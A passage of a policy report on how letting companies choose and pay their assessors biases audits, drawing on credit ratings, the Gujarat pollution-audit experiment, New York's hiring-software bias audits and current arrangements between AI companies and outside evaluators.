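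In Skreta and Veldkamp's theory, the bias affects prices only if buyers don't know that issuers shop for ratings. Buyers who know can mark down every rating, but they can't tell which issuers deserve it.

### Hiring a lenient assessor

A company that knows how auditors differ can choose a lenient one instead of trying several. Suppose one auditor wrongly passes 30 per cent of unsafe companies and passes 97 per cent of safe ones. An unsafe company that hires this auditor is slightly more likely to get a pass than one that secretly tries three of the stricter auditors, and a company that passes still has a 7.2 per cent chance of being unsafe. A register of engagements would show one audit and one pass, which wouldn't arouse suspicion.

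A lenient auditor may be sincere. Readers could correct for the leniency if they knew each auditor's error rate, but measuring that rate requires finding out which of the companies that passed were unsafe.

Bolton and his co-authors show why an assessor might also choose to be lenient. In their model, a rating agency sets a fee and then gets a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad. The agency reports "good" or "bad", and the issuer looks at the report and decides whether to buy and publish it. Nobody buys a bad report, so the agency gets paid only for good ones. If it calls a bad-looking investment good and the investment defaults, investors work out that it lied and ignore its later ratings. The agency therefore inflates when

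fee > e × p × ρ

where e is the chance that its signal is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the reputation it would lose. If the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, bad investments default 25 per cent of the time and the reputation is worth $5 million, the expected cost of lying is $1 million. In a boom, when perhaps only 10 per cent of bad investments default, the expected cost drops to $400,000, and a fee that used to be compatible with honesty no longer is.

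Some investors are sophisticated and understand the rating agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. (A fund manager whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns might not bother to look further.) When more investors are trusting, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge a higher fee. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for a client with large or repeated issues. When the agency rates everything as good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the ratings and trusting ones buy too much, so society would be better off without a rating agency.

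The paper's most surprising result is that two rating agencies can be worse than one, because the issuer decides which ratings investors see. If each agency is honest and right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a bad investment gets at least one good rating 20 per cent of the time with one agency and 36 per cent with two. Competition reduces the gain from inflating ratings, since each good rating is worth less when the issuer can buy another, but it also leaves each agency with less future profit to protect. A single agency is more efficient over a broad range of assumptions in the basic model, and in every case in a version where reputation comes from expected future business.

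If the issuer must pay before it knows the rating, the agency no longer gains by calling a bad investment good, but the issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes. Requiring the agency to publish every rating would prevent that, though an agency paid by results would still have a reason to inflate its ratings. Bolton and colleagues recommend both rules, plus oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency with a guaranteed fee might not work very hard.

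A company with nothing to hide may instead want a strict auditor, because a pass from one convinces people. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, develop this idea for accounting firms. Investors can't see how thorough an audit was, so they rely on the firm's name, and managers who need to convince them will pay for a name they trust. Companies often switched from a local accountant to a national firm when they first sold shares to the public, which fits the theory. But the early studies of audit fees and share prices that Simunic and Stein review gave mixed results. The theory also assumes that readers know which names to trust, and AI auditors have had little time to earn such a reputation.

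### Wanting to be rehired

The economist Linda DeAngelo gave the standard account of pressure on an auditor who already has the job. As Simunic and Stein restate it, an auditor learns about a client in the first year, which makes later audits of that client cheaper to do. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year will cost them, and expect to recover the loss from later fees that exceed the cost of the later work. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers the loss, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

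DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, answered this worry by saying that an auditor who goes easy on one client may lose others if they find out. The fees from those other clients act as a bond against cheating, and a large firm with many clients has more to lose than a small one. DeAngelo concluded that bigger audit firms do better audits. She defined quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounts and report it. The risk of losing fees clearly gives auditors a reason to report breaches. Simunic and Stein complain that its link to discovering them is vague, and that nobody had shown that auditors' costs really fall as they get to know a client.

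The argument can be put as a condition. An auditor who has found a serious problem does better by reporting it when

d × F < x × (L + R)

Here d is how much an honest report raises the chance of dismissal, F is the value of the future fees the auditor would lose, x is the chance that outsiders later discover a cover-up, L is the legal liability that would follow, and R is the business lost through a damaged reputation.

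Suppose an AI auditor earns $500,000 a year from a company, which is within the estimated range for a limited audit at AAL-1, and expects to keep the job for five more years. Suppose also that an honest report would raise the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points. A specialist that couldn't find other work for its staff would lose nearly the whole fee, so F is about $2.5 million (ignoring interest). A firm that could move its staff to other clients would lose only its profit on the job. If that is 30 per cent of the fee, F is $750,000. The table shows how much each auditor would need to have at stake for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty.

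| Chance that outsiders discover a cover-up | Liability and lost reputation needed: specialist | Liability and lost reputation needed: firm with other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $62.5 million | $18.8 million |
| 5% | $25 million | $7.5 million |
| 20% | $6.3 million | $1.9 million |

A small non-profit that doesn't have $25 million can't lose that much in a lawsuit, and a law that gave auditors immunity from lawsuits would remove L from the condition altogether. But the condition includes only money. People who joined an evaluator because they fear AI catastrophe may well report a problem at a financial loss, and accountants' incentives tell us little about how many would.

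The accounting profession used to argue that auditors had too much to lose to compromise their independence. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), a report for the American accountants' professional body, pointed out that the six largest firms had spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993 alone. Those firms earned over $6 billion from audits in 1996, and any threat to a firm's independence put all its audit revenue at risk. The report found no evidence that selling consulting to audit clients made auditors less independent, and at most three of 610 legal claims against the big firms alleged that it had. The small number of allegations is weaker evidence than it looks, since a shareholder who sues can see that the accounts were wrong but will rarely know why the auditor accepted them.

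Four years later Enron collapsed. For Arthur Andersen as a whole, the condition for honesty should have held easily. Even if Enron had been certain to leave, and would otherwise have paid the hoped-for $100 million a year for ten years, Andersen would have lost $1 billion to protect a business that took in more than $8 billion a year. But the firm as a whole didn't sign the opinion, and the condition has to hold for the people who decide what the report says. A Houston partner who lost F would have lost most of a career, while the damage to Andersen's reputation would fall mainly on thousands of other people. A big firm's bond does little good if the people who decide what the report says bear only a small part of the loss.

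### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

All this assumes that the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. The psychologists Max Bazerman and Don Moore, with the economist George Loewenstein, argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most biased audits don't involve that decision. People who have a reason to prefer one conclusion tend to find the evidence for it more convincing, and they sincerely believe they are being fair.

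In one experiment, participants read the same information about a company that was for sale and estimated its value. Those playing the seller's auditor gave higher values than those playing the buyer's auditor, even in private estimates where the goal was accuracy. These participants had no fees to protect and no long relationship with a client, so the assigned role was enough to shift their estimates. The setting was simplified, and professional training and review may reduce the effect, but real auditors also have much stronger ties to their clients than participants who were briefly assigned a role.

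Bazerman and his co-authors thought ambiguity made the problem worse, because a vague standard leaves more room for a convenient interpretation. They also described how small concessions grow. An auditor who accepted something doubtful last year would have to admit that mistake to object to it this year, and at some point unconscious bias can turn into a deliberate cover-up.

If the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties won't help much, because biased auditors will have no reason to think the penalties apply to them. A single contract that can't be renewed would remove the fear of dismissal, but it might not remove the tendency to see things from the client's side. An auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the client would have less reason to take the client's side.

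### What a small pool of assessors changes

Few organisations can audit a frontier AI company, which limits how much a company can shop around. It can't secretly try twenty auditors if only four exist, and people in a small field talk to each other, so a failed audit is harder to hide. But auditors who trained together and use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

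A small pool of auditors probably contains fewer lenient ones, but a company that wants a lenient auditor needs to find only one. If the whole market is six AI companies, a single lenient firm could audit all of them, and its competitors might go out of business before they could show that their audits were better.

The pressure to be rehired depends on the number of clients as well as the number of auditors. The specialist in the earlier example has $2.5 million at stake from each client, a 10 per cent chance of exposure and no legal liability. Covering up for one client saves it an expected $1.25 million. If it audits all six companies in the White House accord and exposure would cost it the other five, the expected loss is also $1.25 million, so it would do equally well by being honest or covering up. With three clients, the expected loss is only $500,000, so it would gain by covering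 up. In DeAngelo's terms, a specialist in frontier AI can hardly post an adequate bond, because there aren't enough frontier AI companies.

Scarce auditors have some bargaining power. If the company had no other auditor to hire, the extra chance of dismissal might be 20 per cent instead of 50, and the auditor with three clients would then break even. However, scarcity helps auditors only if the company must have an audit, because a company that has promised one voluntarily can dismiss a strict auditor without hiring another.

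Brundage and colleagues want the pool of auditors to grow quickly, which would add capacity and more varied expertise. It would also give a company more opinions to choose from, which is how a second rating agency does harm in Bolton's model. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Judging by the models, such terms should be introduced before the pool grows, or at least as it grows.

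### Paying auditors to catch unsafe companies

If fees from companies make auditors too lenient, a government could pay auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, tested this idea in a mathematical model and found that such bounties could prevent a market for good audits from forming.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more than the fees bring in and catches 60 per cent of unsafe behaviour, while careless auditing costs nothing and catches none. The government can't tell which auditors are careful. A company can always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when it sees that its auditor is careful. Cutting corners lets a company develop AI faster, and the first to market wins most of the profit. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so over time auditors and companies copy whichever of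 their peers are doing best.

Bova et al. compared the bounty with "vigilant incentives", a payment that every auditor receives but must return if it missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's profit under each scheme, calculated from the paper's formulas with a payment of 1.2 units.

| What companies do | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Payment with clawback: careful auditor | Payment with clawback: careless auditor |
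|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | –1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always cut corners | –0.28 | 0 | –0.57 | 0 |
| Adapt to the auditor | –1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the result. When an auditor is careful, companies operate safely, so the auditor catches no violations and earns no bounties to cover what it paid for good tools. It therefore stops being careful, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful auditor would still never collect it. In the long run, no auditor invests in quality and the companies remain unsafe.

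The payment with clawback rewards the auditor for deterring bad behaviour as well as for finding it. Many auditors in the model then become careful and many companies become safe, but the improvement is incomplete. When all companies are safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so auditors gradually become careless and unsafe behaviour returns. A much larger payment would keep more auditors careful, but it would also slow down companies whose products carry little risk.

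Bova and his colleagues also varied the size of the market. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference, but paying auditors helped less when the number of AI companies was cut to 10, which is still more than the number of real frontier companies.

Companies in this model must accept the auditor they are matched with, so it shows that good auditing can disappear without auditor shopping but doesn't test the effects of shopping itself. The model also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If the government instead finds out with probability q, and companies adapt to their auditors, then auditors gain from being careful only if the payment is more than 1/q times the extra cost of being careful. The payment would have to be more than twice that cost if the government discovered half of the missed cases, and more than ten times that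 cost if it discovered a tenth.

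## What has been measured when the assessed party chooses

Theory predicts that assessors' opinions will favour whoever chooses the assessor, but not by how much. Measuring this bias requires knowing what the opinion should have been, and usually nobody does. Researchers have instead measured the same thing again, compared assessors paid by different parties, or estimated what another assessor would have concluded. The most convincing study combined a second measurement with a randomised trial.

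### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

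The old system had strict rules, but the regulator hardly checked the audit reports, and everyone involved told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

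The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, which they picked at random, to new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
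- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the researchers also sent the college staff to some plants under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting the visits. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

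Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a made-up figure would make a plant look legal without being suspiciously low.

| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings within the limit, all pollutants: audits minus re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
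| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more plants just below the particle limit than the re-checkers did. The new terms did not reduce the share of plants that filed no report, which was about three in ten in each group.

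In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Duflo and colleagues compared readings within each of these firms and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants on the new terms than at plants on the old terms. The same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it and whether anyone was likely to check, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

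About six months after the last audits, plants on the new terms were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system influence it heavily. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11.

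### What the experiment can and can't credit

Because the researchers assigned the terms at random, they can attribute the improvement to the whole package, but they can't tell how much each part contributed. The plants could no longer select, pay or dismiss their auditors, but the auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, faced re-checks and eventually earned more for being accurate. Of the four powers a company can hold over its assessor, only scope stayed the same, because regulations fixed what an audit covered in both groups.

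Duflo and colleagues found some evidence on the separate parts of the new terms, though it doesn't come from the randomisation. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants on the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Audit firms whose work had just been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, even though those plants still chose and paid them. That evidence is tentative, but it raises the possibility that checking the auditor's work helps somewhat even if the company still chooses the auditor.

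The researchers think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the re-checks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could pocket the extra money or hand it back to the client. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too small to pay for the samples. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

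### Company accounts

Researchers have no comparable experiment on financial audits, so they have to study companies that changed auditors for their own reasons. The obvious test is to compare the audit opinions a company received before and after the change. Early studies found that new auditors gave much the same opinions as the old ones, which seemed to show that shopping was rare or didn't work.

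The accounting researcher Clive Lennox thought this was the wrong comparison. A company in decline may get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have had better odds than if it had stayed. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore estimated what opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision. The method works like this:

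1. Use data on many companies to predict the chance of an unfavourable opinion from a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it changed auditors.
2. Make the prediction twice for every company, once as if it had changed auditors and once as if it hadn't.
3. See whether companies tended to make the decision with the lower predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion.

Suppose one company has a 40 per cent chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and 30 per cent if it switches, while another has a 20 per cent chance if it keeps its auditor and 35 per cent if it switches. If companies are shopping, those like the first will switch more often than those like the second. Lennox found this pattern among British companies, which would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision. A company can therefore also shop by keeping a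 lenient auditor, which a list of auditor changes would not show.

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the same idea to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, when managers presumably had a better idea of what the auditor would conclude.

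These results depend on how accurate the underlying predictions are. If managers know something important about the company that isn't in the data, a sensible change of auditor can look like shopping. A more favourable opinion may also be more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to a different office of the same audit firm. These companies got more favourable opinions on whether they could stay in business, but the researchers concluded that they were mostly looking for larger offices with relevant expertise rather than trying to hide bad news.

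Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports on a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012. The study found that distressed companies could still shop successfully for audit opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor to a board committee, and that shopping was associated with lower audit quality and more reporting failures. If companies had mainly been replacing bad auditors with good ones, audit quality should have risen. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) nevertheless described earlier research on whether shopping works as scarce and mixed.

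Market structure seems to matter. Research described in The Trusted Professional's *Study*, an article for New York accountants, found more opinion shopping where audit firms faced more competition, which is consistent with Bolton's model of rating agencies. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies in Spain got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm, although earlier research in China had found that changing partners also worked. Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from Enron matters may therefore reflect how Andersen was run more than a general weakness of audits.

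Companies may also shop for advice on executive pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* covers large British companies from 2002 to 2008. Executives got bigger salary rises in the year their company changed its main pay consultant, but not when it added more consultants. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new consultant's leniency caused the bigger rises, because a board that had already decided to be generous might have hired a new consultant to design the package.

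### Why consulting fees often show no effect

In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that financially distressed American companies that paid their auditors more for consulting were no less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. This opinion warns that a company may not survive the next year. Audit fees and total fees made no difference either. The study used fees that companies had recently begun to disclose, and it tested an assumption many people held after Enron, that auditors went easy on clients that also bought lucrative consulting. The researchers attributed the result to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

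By contrast, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in another study from the same year that companies that bought more consulting from their auditor made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Later researchers disputed the study's measures of both fees and adjustments, and the question remained open.

The two results may be compatible. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion, the auditor's failure to warn is obvious, and investors have a clear reason to sue. An auditor who allows a small adjustment to profits can defend that decision much more easily. DeFond and his colleagues therefore tested a type of opinion where leniency is especially risky for the auditor.

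Every company in their sample hired its own auditor, so the study compared clients that paid more with clients that paid less. The result is good evidence that a larger fee didn't buy a better going-concern opinion, but it can't show what auditors would have written if somebody else had appointed them. It is also consistent with Lennox's result, because auditors can honestly differ in how readily they issue warnings, and a company can gain by choosing among them even if none would change an opinion for money.

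### House valuations

Before 2009, an American loan officer or mortgage broker could usually choose the appraiser who valued a house. These loan officers and brokers typically earned money only if the loan went through, and a valuation below the price the buyer had agreed to pay could prevent that.

In a 1996 study of home purchases, Man Cho and Isaac Megbolugbe found that only about 5 per cent of valuations were below the contract price. If appraisers had estimated values independently, and contract prices had been about right on average, about half of the valuations should have been low. But appraisers normally knew the contract price before they started. An honest appraiser could reasonably treat a price a willing buyer had agreed to as evidence of the house's value, so the scarcity of low valuations doesn't by itself prove pressure from lenders.

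Refinancing is a better test because there is no new sale price for the appraiser to match. Sumit Agarwal, Itzhak Ben-David and Vincent Yao (2015) compared refinancing valuations with actual sale prices of the same houses, adjusting for market movements, and found that the valuations were more than 5 per cent too high on average.

A bias of 5 per cent can be enough to change the terms of a loan. Suppose a homeowner wants to borrow $200,000 and the lender offers its best terms only up to 80 per cent of the house's value, so the house must be worth at least $250,000. If its true value is $238,000, the loan is 84 per cent of that, but a valuation about 5 per cent too high makes the loan appear to qualify. Agarwal and his colleagues found larger bias around thresholds like this, for borrowers with little equity, and for loans that came through brokers, a pattern that random mistakes by appraisers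 wouldn't produce.

Loans with inflated valuations also defaulted more often, but lenders had already charged higher interest to cover most of the extra risk. A lender that sees thousands of appraisals can limit the harm by learning which ones to distrust and adjusting its rates, but someone who relies on one published opinion about one company can't.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings offer an unusually clean comparison because the two main American agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

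While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised other ratings too.

This evidence is mainly about payment, not selection. Both agencies rated every bond in the comparison, so issuers couldn't have produced the result by hiring one and avoiding the other. The comparison therefore separates the power to pay from the power to choose, which the Gujarat researchers had to change together. However, S&P changed its business model only once, during a recession. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying.

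More recent evidence suggests that the conflict of interest continued. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite a study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang that compared two teams within one agency that rated bundles of debt. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, made more accurate judgements than the team that handled new business, and the differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

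### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has applied the auditee-pays model to AI since July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to get an independent "bias audit" every year and post a summary on their websites. The employer picks the auditor, who can't have a financial stake in the employer or in the result. However, Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors largely decide what access they need, what evidence to collect and how to build test data, and that different test data could produce very different results.

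The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

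For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to count, so one with no posted report may use no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding an audit.

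Some employers were apparently hiding audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were that low. One employer posted a report with low ratios for two groups and later took it down, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

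Employers had a reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $550,000 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The simple model predicts this selective publication, except that the employer can publish nothing instead of finding a second auditor.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for every report they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports, which covered 116 audits by 11 auditors. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers didn't publish only spotless results. (The earlier count of nine in 386 can look inconsistent with this, but the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can still affect many audits.)

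The audits were often poor. In 83 per cent, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the ones the auditor could classify. If all the applicants with missing data had belonged to whichever group was under examination, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28 per cent under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others.

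At least one auditor tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Such an audit can't find bias, because random scores don't systematically favour anyone. Another auditor gave "pass" marks even where most applicants' details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing mark.

They also found little sign that employers changed auditors. Of 25 reports from 2023, they could match 13 with a report from 2024, and the auditor was the same in nearly every pair. This is weak evidence against shopping, since an employer might have chosen a lenient auditor at the start, or might have disliked its first audit and dropped out of the sample by not publishing another.

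DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a review published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate and that it has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

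### How strong the evidence is

The Gujarat experiment is by far the strongest evidence, because it combined random assignment with independent measurements of what the auditors reported. The comparison of S&P and Moody's comes next. It lacks random assignment, but only one agency changed who paid it, so the other provides a benchmark. The refinancing valuations are close behind. Sale prices provide an outside check on them, but borrowers who use brokers may differ from other borrowers in ways that also affect valuations.

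Lennox's estimates and the studies of consulting fees are weaker, because nobody checked the disputed opinions against an independent measurement. The New York evidence is the closest to AI safety audits, but it is weaker still on whether choice makes auditors lenient, since every employer chose its own auditor, leaving no comparison group. It is better evidence that companies withhold results they don't like. Comparisons of how different industries organise their audits are the weakest evidence. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine such systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, but they didn't measure how well any of the systems worked.

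Choosing the assessor did the most harm where opinions were cheap, hard to check and unlikely to get the assessor sued. A Gujarat audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to contain, and nobody routinely repeated those measurements until the experiment. A house valuation cost a few hundred dollars, and usually no one tested it unless the house was sold. Ratings cost more, but a bond could take years to default, and American rating agencies long defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In New York, outsiders couldn't repeat an audit without the applicants' data.

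Going-concern opinions differ on all three counts. Audits of public companies are expensive, a bankruptcy quickly exposes a missing warning, and investors sue. Researchers found no sign that bigger fees bought leniency in these opinions. These industries differ in many other ways, so the link between these three conditions and leniency is a reasonable inference that hasn't been tested. Gujarat does show that penalties on paper aren't enough, because its auditors could lose their certificates for a false report but were hardly deterred while nobody was checking.

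## How AI companies choose, pay and brief their outside assessors

Nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment on AI companies. No regulator assigns them assessors at random, and no second team routinely repeats a sample of the tests, so there is no estimate of how much a company's choice of assessor biases the result. The evidence consists of public information about assessors' terms, a growing set of published reviews, and a few arrangements that became controversial. In a typical engagement, a company asks an outside evaluator to test a new model before release.

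### Deciding whether to ask, and whom

The company usually decides first whether it wants an outside assessment. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to working with outside testers of its safeguards if it deems that a release warrants them and if good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents against a list of criteria, gave that wording 25 per cent for independent replication of tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's association, describes similar discretion, saying that its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when the company has heavily redacted a risk report on a highly capable model, but Anthropic itself judges whether a report meets those conditions.

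Companies rarely say who picks the assessor. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them, and outsiders can supplement either stage. If those teams also chose the outsiders, which would be natural because they know the field best, they would be choosing who checks their own work. In American public companies, a board committee must choose the financial auditor.

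AI companies have few outside assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were a few hundred specialists by adding up the staff of the main organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had much less.

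Most evaluators specialise, so a company that chooses an evaluator also chooses which risks are examined. It will learn about biological risks from SecureBio and mainly about deception from Apollo. Either can do an honest and thorough job without examining the risk that most worries the company's own staff. Evaluators also have some choice. They can't test everything, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators favour engagements where the risk is large or where they expect to learn something new, such as how to use a new kind of access.

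### A confidential contract

The company and the evaluator then agree on scope, access and publication rights. Brundage and colleagues found that they almost always do this in a one-off, confidential contract that even regulators don't normally see. Some companies don't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it, so readers can't ask the testers whether they agree with the company's summary. OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies by publishing excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

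*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between a company and its evaluator settle, in particular, the evaluator's access and independence, the security of the company's information, and legal protection for both sides. Legal protection matters because an evaluator who tries to get past a product's safeguards may be breaking its terms of use, and the company could close the evaluator's account.

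Security measures can conflict with evaluators' independence. A company has good reason to require evaluators to use company laptops and to log which files they open, because those files would be valuable to a thief. But the company could also learn from the logs which problem the evaluators are pursuing before they have finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts company-managed devices and activity logs as reasonable precautions, but warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence or the credibility of their work.

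### Payment, free access and shares

Philanthropists and AI companies together fund most private evaluators. METR said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it used free model access and computing credits from them. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it offers to pay its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Taxpayers fund the UK and US government institutes, but a developer could still stop sending them models.

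Basic audits are cheap by industry standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that one costs $300,000 to $600,000. If the six companies in the White House accord each bought four a year, they would together spend $7.2 million to $14.4 million, a fraction of what Britain spends on its institute.

An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to unreleased models and internal evidence, which only the company can give. DeAngelo argues that an auditor who reports a problem risks losing future fees. METR would risk losing future access, which an organisation that exists to examine frontier models might value more than a fee. Refusing payment therefore removes the financial pressure but not the pressure to keep access, which is harder to quantify.

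Many AI specialists own shares in AI companies, and a favourable audit could make those shares more valuable. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they hold. They don't propose banning every shareholder, because there are so few specialists and because former employees of a private company can't always sell their shares quickly. Someone who recently left a developer could, for example, do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no stake.

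Friendships between assessors and AI company staff are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that its offices are in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers still can't tell how much to discount its findings.

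### Which model, and for how long

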